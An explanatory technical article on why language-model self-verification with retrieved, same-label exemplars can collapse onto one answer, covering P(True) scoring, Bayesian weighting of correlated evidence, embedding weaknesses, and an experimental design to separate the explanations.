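# Confirmation bias in language-model self-verification when the retrieved examples all share one label

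## What happens when a model checks its answer against similar labelled examples?

A large language model picks each word or piece of a word from a probability distribution, so it may give different answers to the same question. Self-verification is a second step in which the same model judges whether a proposed answer is right. To help it judge, developers can put labelled examples in the prompt, usually ones that resemble the case being checked. Similar examples tend to make a model more accurate, but if they all have the same label, an answer that the model gave quite often without them can almost disappear at the checking stage.

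That disappearance might be good reasoning from evidence, or it might be a form of confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of an answer already held or suggested, more than the evidence warrants. No published experiment seems to have tested self-verification with retrieved examples that all share one label. Researchers have studied the parts of this setup separately, so it matters which part each experiment covered.

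### Free answers

The example used throughout is invented, including its numbers. It illustrates how the procedure works and is not evidence of how often anything happens. A software company sorts customer messages under two labels, complaint and praise. One customer writes, "Great, it updated itself again." Many readers would take this as sarcasm, but some customers do like automatic updates, and the text alone doesn't show which the customer meant.

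The system starts with free generation. It prompts the model ten times with the message and the two allowed labels, but no examples or suggested answer. The model answers "complaint" six times and "praise" four times, so both labels become candidate answers.

The answers vary because the model draws its tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary and divides each logit by the temperature. A function called softmax then turns the results into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total over all tokens. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and as the temperature falls towards 0, the chance of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. A model that gives "complaint" a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 would therefore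 always answer "complaint" at temperature 0, and its answers would not reflect the 0.4 it gave to other options. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) sampled five responses per question at temperature 1.0 to get varied candidates to choose from.

Ten draws give only a rough estimate. If the model's true probability of complaint is 0.6, the share of complaints in a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a second batch could easily contain five or eight complaints.

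### Retrieving the exemplars

Next the system looks for precedents in a store of messages that people have already labelled. It finds them with an embedding model, a smaller network that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar content or wording point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

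cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the system embeds the new message, computes its cosine with every stored message, and keeps the k messages that score highest. It then adds these messages and their labels to the prompt, where each labelled message is called an exemplar.

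Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used this kind of retrieval to help models classify political texts. They ranked the stored texts by cosine similarity and attached the labels only afterwards. They tuned k, the number of examples retrieved, on development data and settled on 8, 10 or 20, depending on the dataset. Because the search ignores labels, the retrieved examples can all share one label.

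In the running example, k is 5. All five neighbours share the word "great" with the new message and are labelled "praise".

### The two prompts

The exemplars influence the model through in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Here is the prompt for free generation, cut to its essentials:

```
Label this message as complaint or praise.
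"Great, it updated itself again."
Label:
```

And here is the prompt for verification:

```
Messages with their labels:
"Great update, everything runs faster."     praise
"Great app, it just works."                 praise
"It updated overnight and looks great."     praise
"Great that it saves my files by itself."   praise
"Great, it works again since the update."   praise

New message: "Great, it updated itself again."
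Suggested label: praise
Is the suggested label right? True or False:
```

Three things arrived together: a set of exemplars, a proposed answer, and a yes/no question in place of an open one.

The system could let the model write out its verdict. Often it reads a probability instead, without generating any text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the standard way of doing this and named it P(True). They sampled an answer from the model at temperature 1, showed the model the question again with that answer filled in, offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded how much probability it put on each. Many later versions skip the letters and read the words. If a is the logit of the token "True" at the end of the prompt and b the logit of "False", a softmax over just these two gives

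P(True) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the gap between the logits counts. Equal logits give 0.5. In the running example "True" leads "False" by 3.2, which gives 0.96.

Implementations of P(True) differ in small ways that can change the score. "True", "true" and "True" with a leading space are separate tokens in most vocabularies. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, pools the probability of all such variants, whereas Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, take the highest logit among the variants of "True" and the highest among those of "False". One variant in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, leaves out "False" and uses the probability of "True" among all possible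 next tokens. A P(True) of 0.96 in one paper is therefore not quite the same quantity as 0.96 in another. How well each version tracks correctness varies with the model and the task.

A system can run the same check on the other candidate label. The two results need not add up to 1, and a model may well call both labels right when someone suggests them one at a time. The running example assumes the results do add up to 1, so "complaint" gets the remaining 0.04.

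In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues included up to twenty labelled examples in the P(True) verification prompt and found that this mainly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. They picked the examples at random. If a pool is split evenly between two labels, all the examples in a random set of twenty will share a label about once in half a million sets. Nearest-neighbour retrieval doesn't make this similarly unlikely, because it picks examples from one small region of the pool, where they may all have the same label.

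### Why people build such systems

A model's confidence in its own answer depends on what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes unaided self-checking prone to failure in an unfamiliar domain, and that labelled examples are the most direct way to convey human judgement to the model. This seems right for a case like the company's messages, because a model can't infer from general knowledge whether this firm files sarcastic thanks under complaint, but it might be able to from a few past decisions.

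There is good evidence that similar examples help, but it comes from first-pass labelling, not verification. On one dataset, Mishra and colleagues had Mistral-7B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. With only the written category definitions in its prompt, the model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.548 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found). Adding the twenty most similar labelled examples raised the score to 0.774. The gain depended on similarity. Examples chosen at random lowered the score in all twelve comparisons, across two models and three datasets.

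They also tried leaving out the language model and giving each text the most common label among its neighbours. On the violence reports and a second dataset of party manifestos, this vote recovered 74 to 93 per cent of Mistral's gain, so most of what the examples contributed was already in their labels. Some designs also leave the model out at this stage. *Case as Judge* (2026), for example, moderates content by counting one vote for each stored precedent that is similar enough to the new post.

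Banks and other regulated firms have further reasons to use retrieved examples. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a system that sorts trade-finance documents into 80 categories. The documents must stay on the premises, the categories are specific to the customer, and each category starts with only a few labelled documents. Retraining a model triggers a governance review that can take weeks, while adding a labelled document to the store changes no weights. Auditors also want to trace each decision to similar documents already on file, which retrieval allows. The system processed 30,233 documents and asked people to correct 1,945. It reached a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories, each counting equally) of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for a model without examples.

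HIRA is close to the procedure described here, except that its first guess comes from retrieval instead of free generation. When the retrieved documents point clearly enough to one category, the system usually accepts it without consulting a language model. It sends the other cases to a verifier model, along with the top three to five exemplars. The system accepts the verifier's label only if the verifier reports high enough confidence and the label appears among the exemplars. Otherwise, the document goes to a person. If the exemplars all share one label, the system can accept only that label by itself, and a verifier that prefers another can only send the document to a person. This is a sensible safeguard as long as the verifier still sometimes disagrees with the exemplars.

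*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, uses a similar check outside document sorting. Its judge model receives the three nearest human-labelled cases before it gives a yes/no verdict. The judge grades the conduct of other models, so this is verification with retrieved examples but not self-verification.

An inflated probability matters because it can let a wrong answer skip human review. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, which accepts a model's answer if its first-token probability clears a threshold and otherwise sends it to human annotators. With a threshold of 0.9, "Great, it updated itself again." would be labelled as praise without anyone reading it. The free answers, at 0.6 and 0.4, would have sent the message to a person.

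### Measuring the collapse

Entropy puts a number on how divided a set of answers is. For candidate answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a single certain answer gives 0. With one-word labels it is enough to count how often each appears. Longer answers need grouping first, because two differently worded sentences may give the same answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, list a measure of that kind, semantic entropy, among the 19 uncertainty methods they compare. P(True) is on their list too, in a separate family of methods that query the model about its own answer.

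| | Complaint | Praise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation, ten samples | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| Verification with five praise exemplars | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.24 bits |

Here, a collapse means a shift of nearly all probability to one candidate answer when free generation was divided. Entropy measures the size of such a shift but not its direction. In the example, verification overturned the majority answer, complaint. If it had instead reinforced that answer by giving complaint 0.96, the entropy after verification would still be 0.24 bits. The odds on praise went from 3 to 2 against to 24 to 1 in favour, a 36-fold increase. Whether five similar messages can justify an increase that large depends on how much independent information they provide.

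The two rows of the table also use different measures. The first is a count of sampled answers and the second is a probability calculated from a pair of logits, so part of the drop could come from the change of measure even if the exemplars had no effect. A fair test would need intermediate prompts. One would keep the five exemplars but ask the open question, "complaint or praise?" Another would suggest praise and ask for True or False, with no exemplars. If only the first prompt raises praise to 0.96, the labels are responsible, and if the second does, the suggestion or the yes/no format is responsible.

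## When is settling on one answer an error, and when is it sound inference?

Five similar messages labelled "praise" are evidence that the new one is praise too, so leaning further towards praise after seeing them isn't in itself a bias. The shift becomes an error if it is larger than the evidence justifies, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how large it should be.

### Five exemplars under Bayes' rule

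In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two answers before the new evidence is considered. Free generation gave praise 0.40 and complaint 0.60, so the prior odds for praise are 2:3. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if each answer is correct. Suppose a retrieved example is labelled "praise" 80 per cent of the time when the new message is praise and 40 per cent of the time when it is a complaint. Each example labelled "praise" then doubles the odds for praise.

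If the five exemplars are independent, they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. The posterior odds are then 64:3, a probability of 96 per cent. The verification step produced almost exactly this probability, so settling on one answer in the running example could be entirely sound.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that, given the new message's true label, the label on one exemplar gives no further information about the label on another. Five near-duplicates violate it. If one customer sent the same message five times and an annotator gave every copy the same label, the five labels reflect a single decision and should count once. The odds of praise are then 4:3, a probability of 57 per cent. Praise is still the more likely label, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 would send the message to a person.

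Most retrieved sets probably lie somewhere in between. The five neighbours in the example are different messages, but retrieval found them all through the same feature, the word "great" in a remark about the app. If that word is a poor guide to what this customer meant, it is a poor guide in all five cases at once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases from work by Clemen and Winkler in 1985. When the errors of k sources have a correlation of ρ with each other, the k sources are worth

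k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five exemplars that would each double the odds alone, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Worth in independent exemplars | Probability of praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 57% |

A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the probability below the threshold. The formula is exact for normally distributed errors, but errors in labels are not normally distributed, so the middle rows are approximate. For two-valued reports, Shao and colleagues calculated slightly lower values. By their calculation, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

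The model's prior of 0.40 is also uncertain, because it comes from ten samples. If the exemplars count once, moving the prior by up to one standard deviation (0.15) either way gives a final probability of praise between 40 and 71 per cent.

### Do models notice that evidence overlaps?

Some models correctly account for overlap between reports, at least when the prompt describes it. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes/no fact and two sources. Each source issued three reports, and each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so a short program could calculate the correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of that probability in all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

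Other models overcounted reports that were not independent. Three reports from one source that always agreed were together worth only one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.9 independent reports. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, weighted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error and mostly stayed too close to the prior.

Telling a model to count each source once doesn't reliably fix this. In puzzles where the reports were independent, the instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Treating five independent precedents as one would be the same mistake.

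Retrieved examples normally come with no statement of how they depend on each other, and such a statement might not help. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested judge models on claims about invented people, where the reports were the main evidence. Two locally run judges accepted far more false claims when given three reports instead of one, and a note that the copies shared one source made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the note. It also accepted false claims more often when the three reports were worded differently (100 per cent) than when they were identical (76 per cent), although different wording doesn't establish that reports are independent.

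Models differ widely in how much they respond to whether reports are independent. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, asked models to choose between two disputed claims and varied whether the supporting reports rested on independent evidence. This moved the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, but those of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B by less than one. GPT-6 Sol did respond to other evidence, switching sides every time the researchers swapped the two sources' track records. These three studies used written reports instead of labelled exemplars, so they make overcounting a plausible cause of the collapse but don't measure it in that setting.

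### How common the label is

The strength of unanimity as evidence depends on the mix of labels in the store. If 90 per cent of the stored messages are praise and the system draws five at random, all five will be praise 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), whether the new message is praise or a complaint. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 2:3. Unanimity is usually more informative with nearest-neighbour retrieval, which selects messages by similarity rather than at random. But if the store holds no complaints, every search returns only praise, and the unanimity provides no evidence about the new message.

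A lopsided store can still be evidence of how common praise and complaints are overall. If it is a fair sample of what customers send, praise is nine times as common as complaint, and a model whose odds were based on equal rates should multiply them by 9. That would raise the odds of praise from 2:3 to 6:1, or 86 per cent. This correction applies once to every message and should not be repeated for each of the five labels.

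The company could estimate the likelihood ratio from its stored messages. For each message, it would hide the label, retrieve the five nearest neighbours from the rest of the store, and note whether all five are praise. Suppose this happens for 60 per cent of the praise messages and 15 per cent of the complaints. The unanimous set has a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves the odds of praise from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73 per cent. This method treats the five labels as one piece of evidence, so it doesn't assume they are independent, and the two percentages already reflect the store's mix of labels. It needs stored complaints, and it will give misleading results if new messages differ much from old ones.

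Exemplars that only show that "great" often goes with praise are also partly redundant, because the model's 0.40 for praise already reflected that word. A stricter check would use only stored messages on which the model's free answers were also divided.

### What psychologists mean by confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for partiality towards "a hypothesis in hand" as well as towards existing beliefs. This partiality is usually unwitting. It also occurs when people have no stake in the answer, so the term can apply to a language model without implying that the model wants something to be true. The bias can affect how someone searches for, interprets or weighs evidence.

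In the classic experiment on search, Wason (1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing order". Most students formed a narrower idea, such as "goes up by two", and proposed triples that fitted both their idea and the real rule. Only six students announced the right rule at their first attempt. They had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first announcement was wrong.

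In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Klayman and Ha argued that much of this isn't a bias. They described a "positive test strategy", which means examining cases where one expects the property to appear, and showed that it is often a good way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. If the real rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tested "goes up by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have learned of the mistake at once. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every sequence that fits the students' rule also fits the real one, so no positive test can show that their rule is wrong.

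Nearest-neighbour retrieval doesn't fit the idea of biased search very well. Unless a developer adds the suggested label to the query, the search doesn't use the candidate answers, so it can't favour one of them as a person with a hypothesis might. The results may still be one-sided. The most useful precedent here would be a sarcastic "great" labelled as a complaint, but a search for similar wording might not return it.

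Biased reading means seeing the same material differently because of an expectation. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test. The group that believed she came from a well-off family rated her work above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Five sincere examples might similarly lead a model to read "Great, it updated itself again" as sincere. This isn't obviously wrong, because people also use context to interpret ambiguous language. We also can't tell from P(True) alone whether the examples changed how the model read the message or only how much weight it gave each label.

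Biased weighting is the closest match. Nickerson describes how people commonly neglect the likelihood ratio by considering how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. In some experiments, people who drew a coloured bead from a bag grew more confident in their guess about the bag's contents, even though that colour was equally likely if they were wrong. A model that became more confident after seeing five praise labels from a store that contains no complaints would be making the same mistake.

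Language models can fail to act on evidence they have read. In one condition of *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judge models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence conflicted but a judge still chose one side, its list usually included evidence against that side. The lists of two open-weight judges did so less often, in 47 and 35 per cent of such cases. Unanimous exemplars provide no opposing evidence to list, and the only thing against their shared label is the model's own earlier leaning towards complaint.

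### Is confirmation bias the right name?

That leaning is a problem for the name. A model biased towards answers it already held should have kept to complaint.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of resistance. They recorded how a model divided its probability between answers, then had a tool or a user propose one, and fitted

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the evidence

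Under Bayes' rule, w, the weight on the prior odds, is 1. A model that overweighted its earlier view would have a w above 1. In tests of twelve models across eight domains, every measured w was below 1, meaning the models gave their initial leanings too little weight. On arithmetic problems, w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The evidence in these tests was a proposed answer rather than a set of exemplars, but if the pattern carries over to exemplars, the collapse onto one answer is due more to overweighting the prompt than to overweighting an earlier view.

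The term "confirmation bias" can still fit if the "hypothesis in hand" is the suggested label. AI researchers already use it that way. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) applies it to a model that follows the slant of a leading question, such as one that asks which health risks of MSG scientists have proved, and describes the effect as a shift in the model's probabilities over hidden concepts. But every informative prompt shifts a model's probabilities, so a shift counts as bias only when it exceeds some benchmark, such as the Bayesian one above.

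Other names are more specific about the cause. Anchoring is the pull of a value that someone happens to mention. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with pairs of prompts that asked a manager how much of a budget to allocate. One prompt in each pair first asked whether the manager meant to allocate more than some arbitrary figure, such as 87 per cent. Anchoring is the better name if suggesting "praise" without any exemplars raises its probability. Copying fits if the model repeats the label of a similar exemplar whether or not that label is informative. If the model treats overlapping exemplars as separate evidence, the error is what researchers call correlation neglect in people.

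A model is miscalibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 0.96 are right less than 96 per cent of the time. The term doesn't imply a cause, so it is the safest description when nobody has compared the possible causes.

### When people disagree about the label

So far we have assumed that the message has one true label. That is reasonable if "praise" describes what the customer meant, because someone could ask the customer. But if it describes how people read the message, there may be no single right label. Suppose 60 of 100 readers call it a complaint and 40 call it praise. The best probability for complaint is then 0.6, and a score close to 0 or 1 is wrong.

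If a system gives complaint a probability of q, its average squared error exceeds the lowest possible value by (q − 0.6)². A q of 0.04, as in the running example, adds 0.31. A q of 0.96 adds 0.13, even though it favours the majority's label. The system can choose one label without error, since it has to file the message somewhere. Its mistake is being nearly certain, which keeps a person from looking at the message.

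Standard calibration checks can hide this problem because they usually compare a model's confidence with the majority label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset in which one group of items had a 70/30 split between two labels. They adjusted a classifier's temperature to make its confidence match the majority labels. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.3 to 1.1 per cent when measured against the majority labels, but increased it from 6.3 to 9.6 per cent when measured against labels drawn from the actual split.

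The same problem appeared on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how each pair of sentences relates. Calibrating one language model, RoBERTa-Large, on majority labels left a gap of 10.6 per cent between its predictions and the spread of human answers. Calibrating it on a single randomly chosen person's answer per item reduced the gap to 2.8 per cent.

Keeping only majority labels can also make the exemplars look more unanimous than the annotators were. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators labelled each of the five neighbours as praise. A store that keeps only the majority label will show five praise labels. If it instead kept one randomly chosen annotator's label for each message, all five would be praise only 17 per cent of the time.

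### A test that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could separate these explanations by extending the two intermediate prompts described earlier into a design that crosses two tasks with four exemplar conditions. The model either generates a label or verifies a suggested one, and it sees no exemplars, only praise, only complaints or a mixture. The experimenter runs every message through all eight combinations, each in a fresh context so that one answer can't influence another. The exemplar sets should be equally similar to the new message so that, as far as possible, only their labels differ. Zhang and colleagues used a comparable design to cross the reliability, quality and independence of evidence.

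The main measure is the log-odds of praise against complaint. For generation, the experimenter can read the probabilities of the two labels directly. Verification needs two prompts, because a model may tend to answer "True" whatever the suggestion. With logit p meaning ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds for praise are

L = ½ [logit P(True, praise suggested) − logit P(True, complaint suggested)]

and the subtraction cancels a general tendency to agree. If the model gave 0.96 when the prompt suggested praise but also 0.40 when it suggested complaint, L would correspond to odds of 6:1, or 86 per cent, instead of 96.

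Here are invented results for four of the eight conditions, as odds for praise after this correction:

| | No exemplars | Five praise exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | 2:3 | 4:1 |
| Verify | 1:1 | 24:1 |

The exemplars multiply the odds by 6 in generation and by 24 in verification. The ratio of those effects, 4, is the interaction (a difference of ln 4, or about 1.4, in log-odds). It measures the effect of combining verification with the exemplars, beyond the separate effect of each. An interaction doesn't prove an error, since the model might have underweighted the exemplars in generation. But if the hidden-label check had given a likelihood ratio of 4, the model would be overweighting the exemplars in both tasks, and more so in verification.

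The experimenter should also measure accuracy, counting how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right when exemplars are added. Similar examples help on average, so overall accuracy could rise even as it falls on messages with misleading unanimous neighbours. For the same reason, it makes sense to check calibration separately for divided messages with unanimous exemplars, and to compare scores on disputed messages with the spread of human labels.

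Adding a condition with five near-duplicates of one message, instead of five different messages, would help show whether the model uses the examples as evidence or copies their label, because the two explanations predict different results in that condition.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sound inference | Near-duplicates move the odds less than different messages do, and answers scored at 0.9 are right about 90 per cent of the time |
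| Copying | The exemplars' label moves the odds in both tasks, even when the hidden-label check shows that it carries no information |
| Correlation neglect | Five near-duplicates move the odds as much as five different messages |
| Anchoring | The suggested label gains probability even without exemplars |
| Confirmation bias | Exemplars count for more when they agree with the suggested label than when they contradict it |

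More than one of these could be true. The mixed set is a control for the last row, because examples of any kind might make a model more likely to answer "True". If five examples labeled "praise" raise agreement with "praise" more than they lower agreement with "complaint", and the mixed set produces no such imbalance, the model is giving more weight to evidence that fits the suggested answer.

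## Why do the retrieved examples all point one way?

The search that found the five praise messages ignored their labels, so the agreement among the labels must come from the contents of the store, what the embedding model responds to, or what the system puts into the query. The cause determines how much weight the agreement deserves as evidence.

### Messages with the same label lie close together

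The most benign explanation is that similar inputs often have the same label. Machine-learning researchers call this the smoothness assumption, and every nearest-neighbour method depends on it. If the embedding model puts sincere praise in one region and complaints in another, a message in the middle of the praise region has only praise around it, and a good search should return examples that all share that label.

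Average agreement between neighbours is a poor guide to how often the retrieved examples all share one label. Suppose that, on average, 80 per cent of a praise message's neighbours are also praise. If the labels in a set of five were independent, all five would be praise for 33 per cent of praise messages (0.8⁵). If instead four-fifths of praise messages had only praise as neighbours and the rest had only complaints, average agreement would still be 80 per cent, but every set would be unanimous, and one in five would unanimously have the wrong label.

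Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* that "almost all" retrieved examples share a label, but they give no rate. Their example is sentiment classification, where the top neighbours of a positive text are all likely to be positive too.

They then tested whether models follow that shared label. They gave each of four models from 2023 five exemplars on nine classification datasets covering sentiment, inference, paraphrase, hate speech and topic. Besides ordinary retrieval, they used the correct answers to create two artificial conditions. In one, they retrieved the nearest neighbours only from the true class, and in the other, only from the other classes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without exemplars.

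| Model | Ordinary retrieval | True class only | Other classes only | Part of the last change due to switches between allowed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +22.0 | +17.4 | −17.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-3 | +16.7 | +10.3 | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.4 | +19.4 | −12.5 | −9.8 |
| Llama 2 13B (seven datasets) | +18.3 | +27.2 | −15.3 | −16.5 |

Seven of the nine datasets have only two labels, so in those datasets every example in an "other classes" set had the same wrong label. These sets made three of the four models much less accurate. Llama 2 mostly copied the wrong label, but ChatGPT often didn't. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 29.8 points because it gave more answers that the scoring script couldn't match to either label. None of the drop came from switches between "positive" and "negative".

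This happened because the prompts named the task but didn't list the labels, so the model had to learn from the exemplars which words it could use, and a unanimous set showed it only one. That would also explain why, in the table, ChatGPT and GPT-3 did worse with exemplars from the true class alone than with ordinary retrieval, even though every label they saw was the right one. The prompts in the running example name both labels, which should remove most of this problem. When Long and colleagues listed the labels in the instructions and gave no exemplars, more than 99 per cent of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-3 used one of those labels.

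Among answers that used an allowed label both with and without exemplars, ordinary retrieval changed 11 to 16 per cent from wrong to right and 6 to 12 per cent from right to wrong, depending on the model. Long and colleagues don't report the most useful figure, which is how many of the newly wrong answers followed exemplars that all shared one label.

Some researchers try to make retrieved labels agree more. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, argue that plain retrieval doesn't guarantee enough agreement. Their method moves each stored vector V towards U, the average vector of all examples with the same label:

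W = λV + (1 − λ)U

A smaller λ pulls each class more tightly together. The new input has no label yet, so the method moves it towards the average of all the class centres. The method was more accurate than plain retrieval on several benchmarks. It suits cases where the neighbouring examples' label is correct for the new input. For the sarcastic message, it could remove the one complaint that plain retrieval might have found.

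### The search responds to wording more than to meaning

Two messages can be close because they share a topic and most of their words, yet differ in the feature that decides the label. Negation is the best-studied such feature. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and a negated version. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence nearer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

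The models did better over the whole benchmark than that example suggests. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed them closer to each other than to the negated version 77 per cent of the time. This fell to about half for roughly similar sentences and to under 1 per cent for unrelated ones. So in a store of customer messages, a contradiction in nearly the same words would usually outrank an agreeing message on another subject.

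*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that text encoders respond weakly to antonyms as well as to the word "not". Models that match text with audio have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compared caption edits that reversed whether a sound was present with edits that replaced one sound with another. In one family of models, the reversal moved the caption's vector 0.30 times as far as the replacement did, and in another model only 0.12 times as far.

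The vector may still contain information about the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that match text with images and found that adding "not" shifted the text vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31 per cent of its length. The models failed because the similarity score made poor use of that shift. Cao's related remedy measures how much each dimension helps to separate paraphrases from negations, then gives the helpful dimensions more weight, without retraining the embedding model.

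None of these studies tested sarcasm. It is probably harder, because a sarcastic message may contain no word that marks it as one.

A search that is insensitive to meaning returns unanimous labels only when the shared wording goes with one label in that particular store. If the company's store held many messages like "Not a great update", a search that gave little weight to "not" would return both complaints and praise. If nearly all the stored messages that combine "great" with an update are praise, the search will usually return five praise labels, whether the new customer is sincere or sarcastic. Those labels reflect what people usually mean by such words, so they can't help determine what this customer meant.

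### Some messages crowd out others

A store with far more praise than complaints will often return only praise, as the base-rate calculation in the previous section showed for random draws. Nearest-neighbour search can add to the imbalance. Rare complaints are spread thinly, so the nearest one is likely to be further from the new message than it would be in a balanced store, and several praise messages may rank above it.

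A category with only three stored examples can also supply at most three of the five retrieved examples, so it can never produce a unanimous set, while a large category can. This would matter in a system such as the trade-finance one described earlier, where each category started with only a few labelled documents. For a document from a small category, the verifier may receive a mixed set at best.

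Duplicate examples also take up places in the prompt. The usual scoring rule, set out in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026), compares each stored example with the new input but not with other stored examples. A copy of the best match therefore gets the same score as the original and takes the next place. If one customer's message is saved five times, it can fill the whole prompt.

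Researchers usually keep test inputs out of the store. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), for example, draws its test inputs and stored examples from separate parts of each dataset. That prevents the search from finding the test question itself, but it doesn't remove duplicates within the store. A sample prompt from Long and colleagues for a question-sorting task lists the same question about underage drinking twice, with the same label. This could be a misprint, but searching a store with duplicates would also produce it.

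*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes later methods that also favor variety. Some use determinantal point processes, which assign lower probability to sets whose members are more alike. According to the paper, these methods increase variety only among the embeddings. This reduces duplication, but five very different messages can still all be praise. For the company, removing duplicates would make the five labels more independent, and so better evidence, but might not bring in a complaint.

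### One label has no examples at all

A search can't retrieve examples of a label, such as "complaint", if nobody has stored any. *Incomplete In-Context Learning* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why a store may lack a label. A new category may come into use before anyone updates the store, a category may be so rare that no example of it has come up, or annotators may label only the cases of interest.

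The researchers deliberately removed labels from the store of examples and measured how much accuracy fell. InternVL 2.5 8B, a model that reads images, classified pictures of ten kinds of object with 93.7 per cent accuracy when the store covered all ten labels and 88.5 per cent when one label was missing. It scored 86.7 per cent without any examples, so an incomplete store still helped a little. The paper also reports 88.5 per cent for a store with only one label left, but it describes a gradual decline, so one of the two 88.5 per cent figures may be an error.

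If all the examples in a store have the same label, so do all the retrieved examples, which makes this experiment similar to the case in question. Wang and colleagues also ran it on text, using SST-5, a dataset of film reviews rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Each prompt contained ten examples. Their remedy, Iterative Judgments and Integrated Prediction, replaces the single question with one yes/no question per label. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version that needs no training.

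| Method and store | GLM4 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, one label in the store | 38.5 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, four labels | 50.0 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Yes/no questions, one label | 51.3 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| Yes/no questions, four labels | 54.1 | 53.6 | 56.0 |

Using a one-label store instead of a four-label store lowered ordinary retrieval's score by 11.5 points with GLM4 but only half a point with Qwen2.5. The yes/no method did better than ordinary retrieval with every model and both stores.

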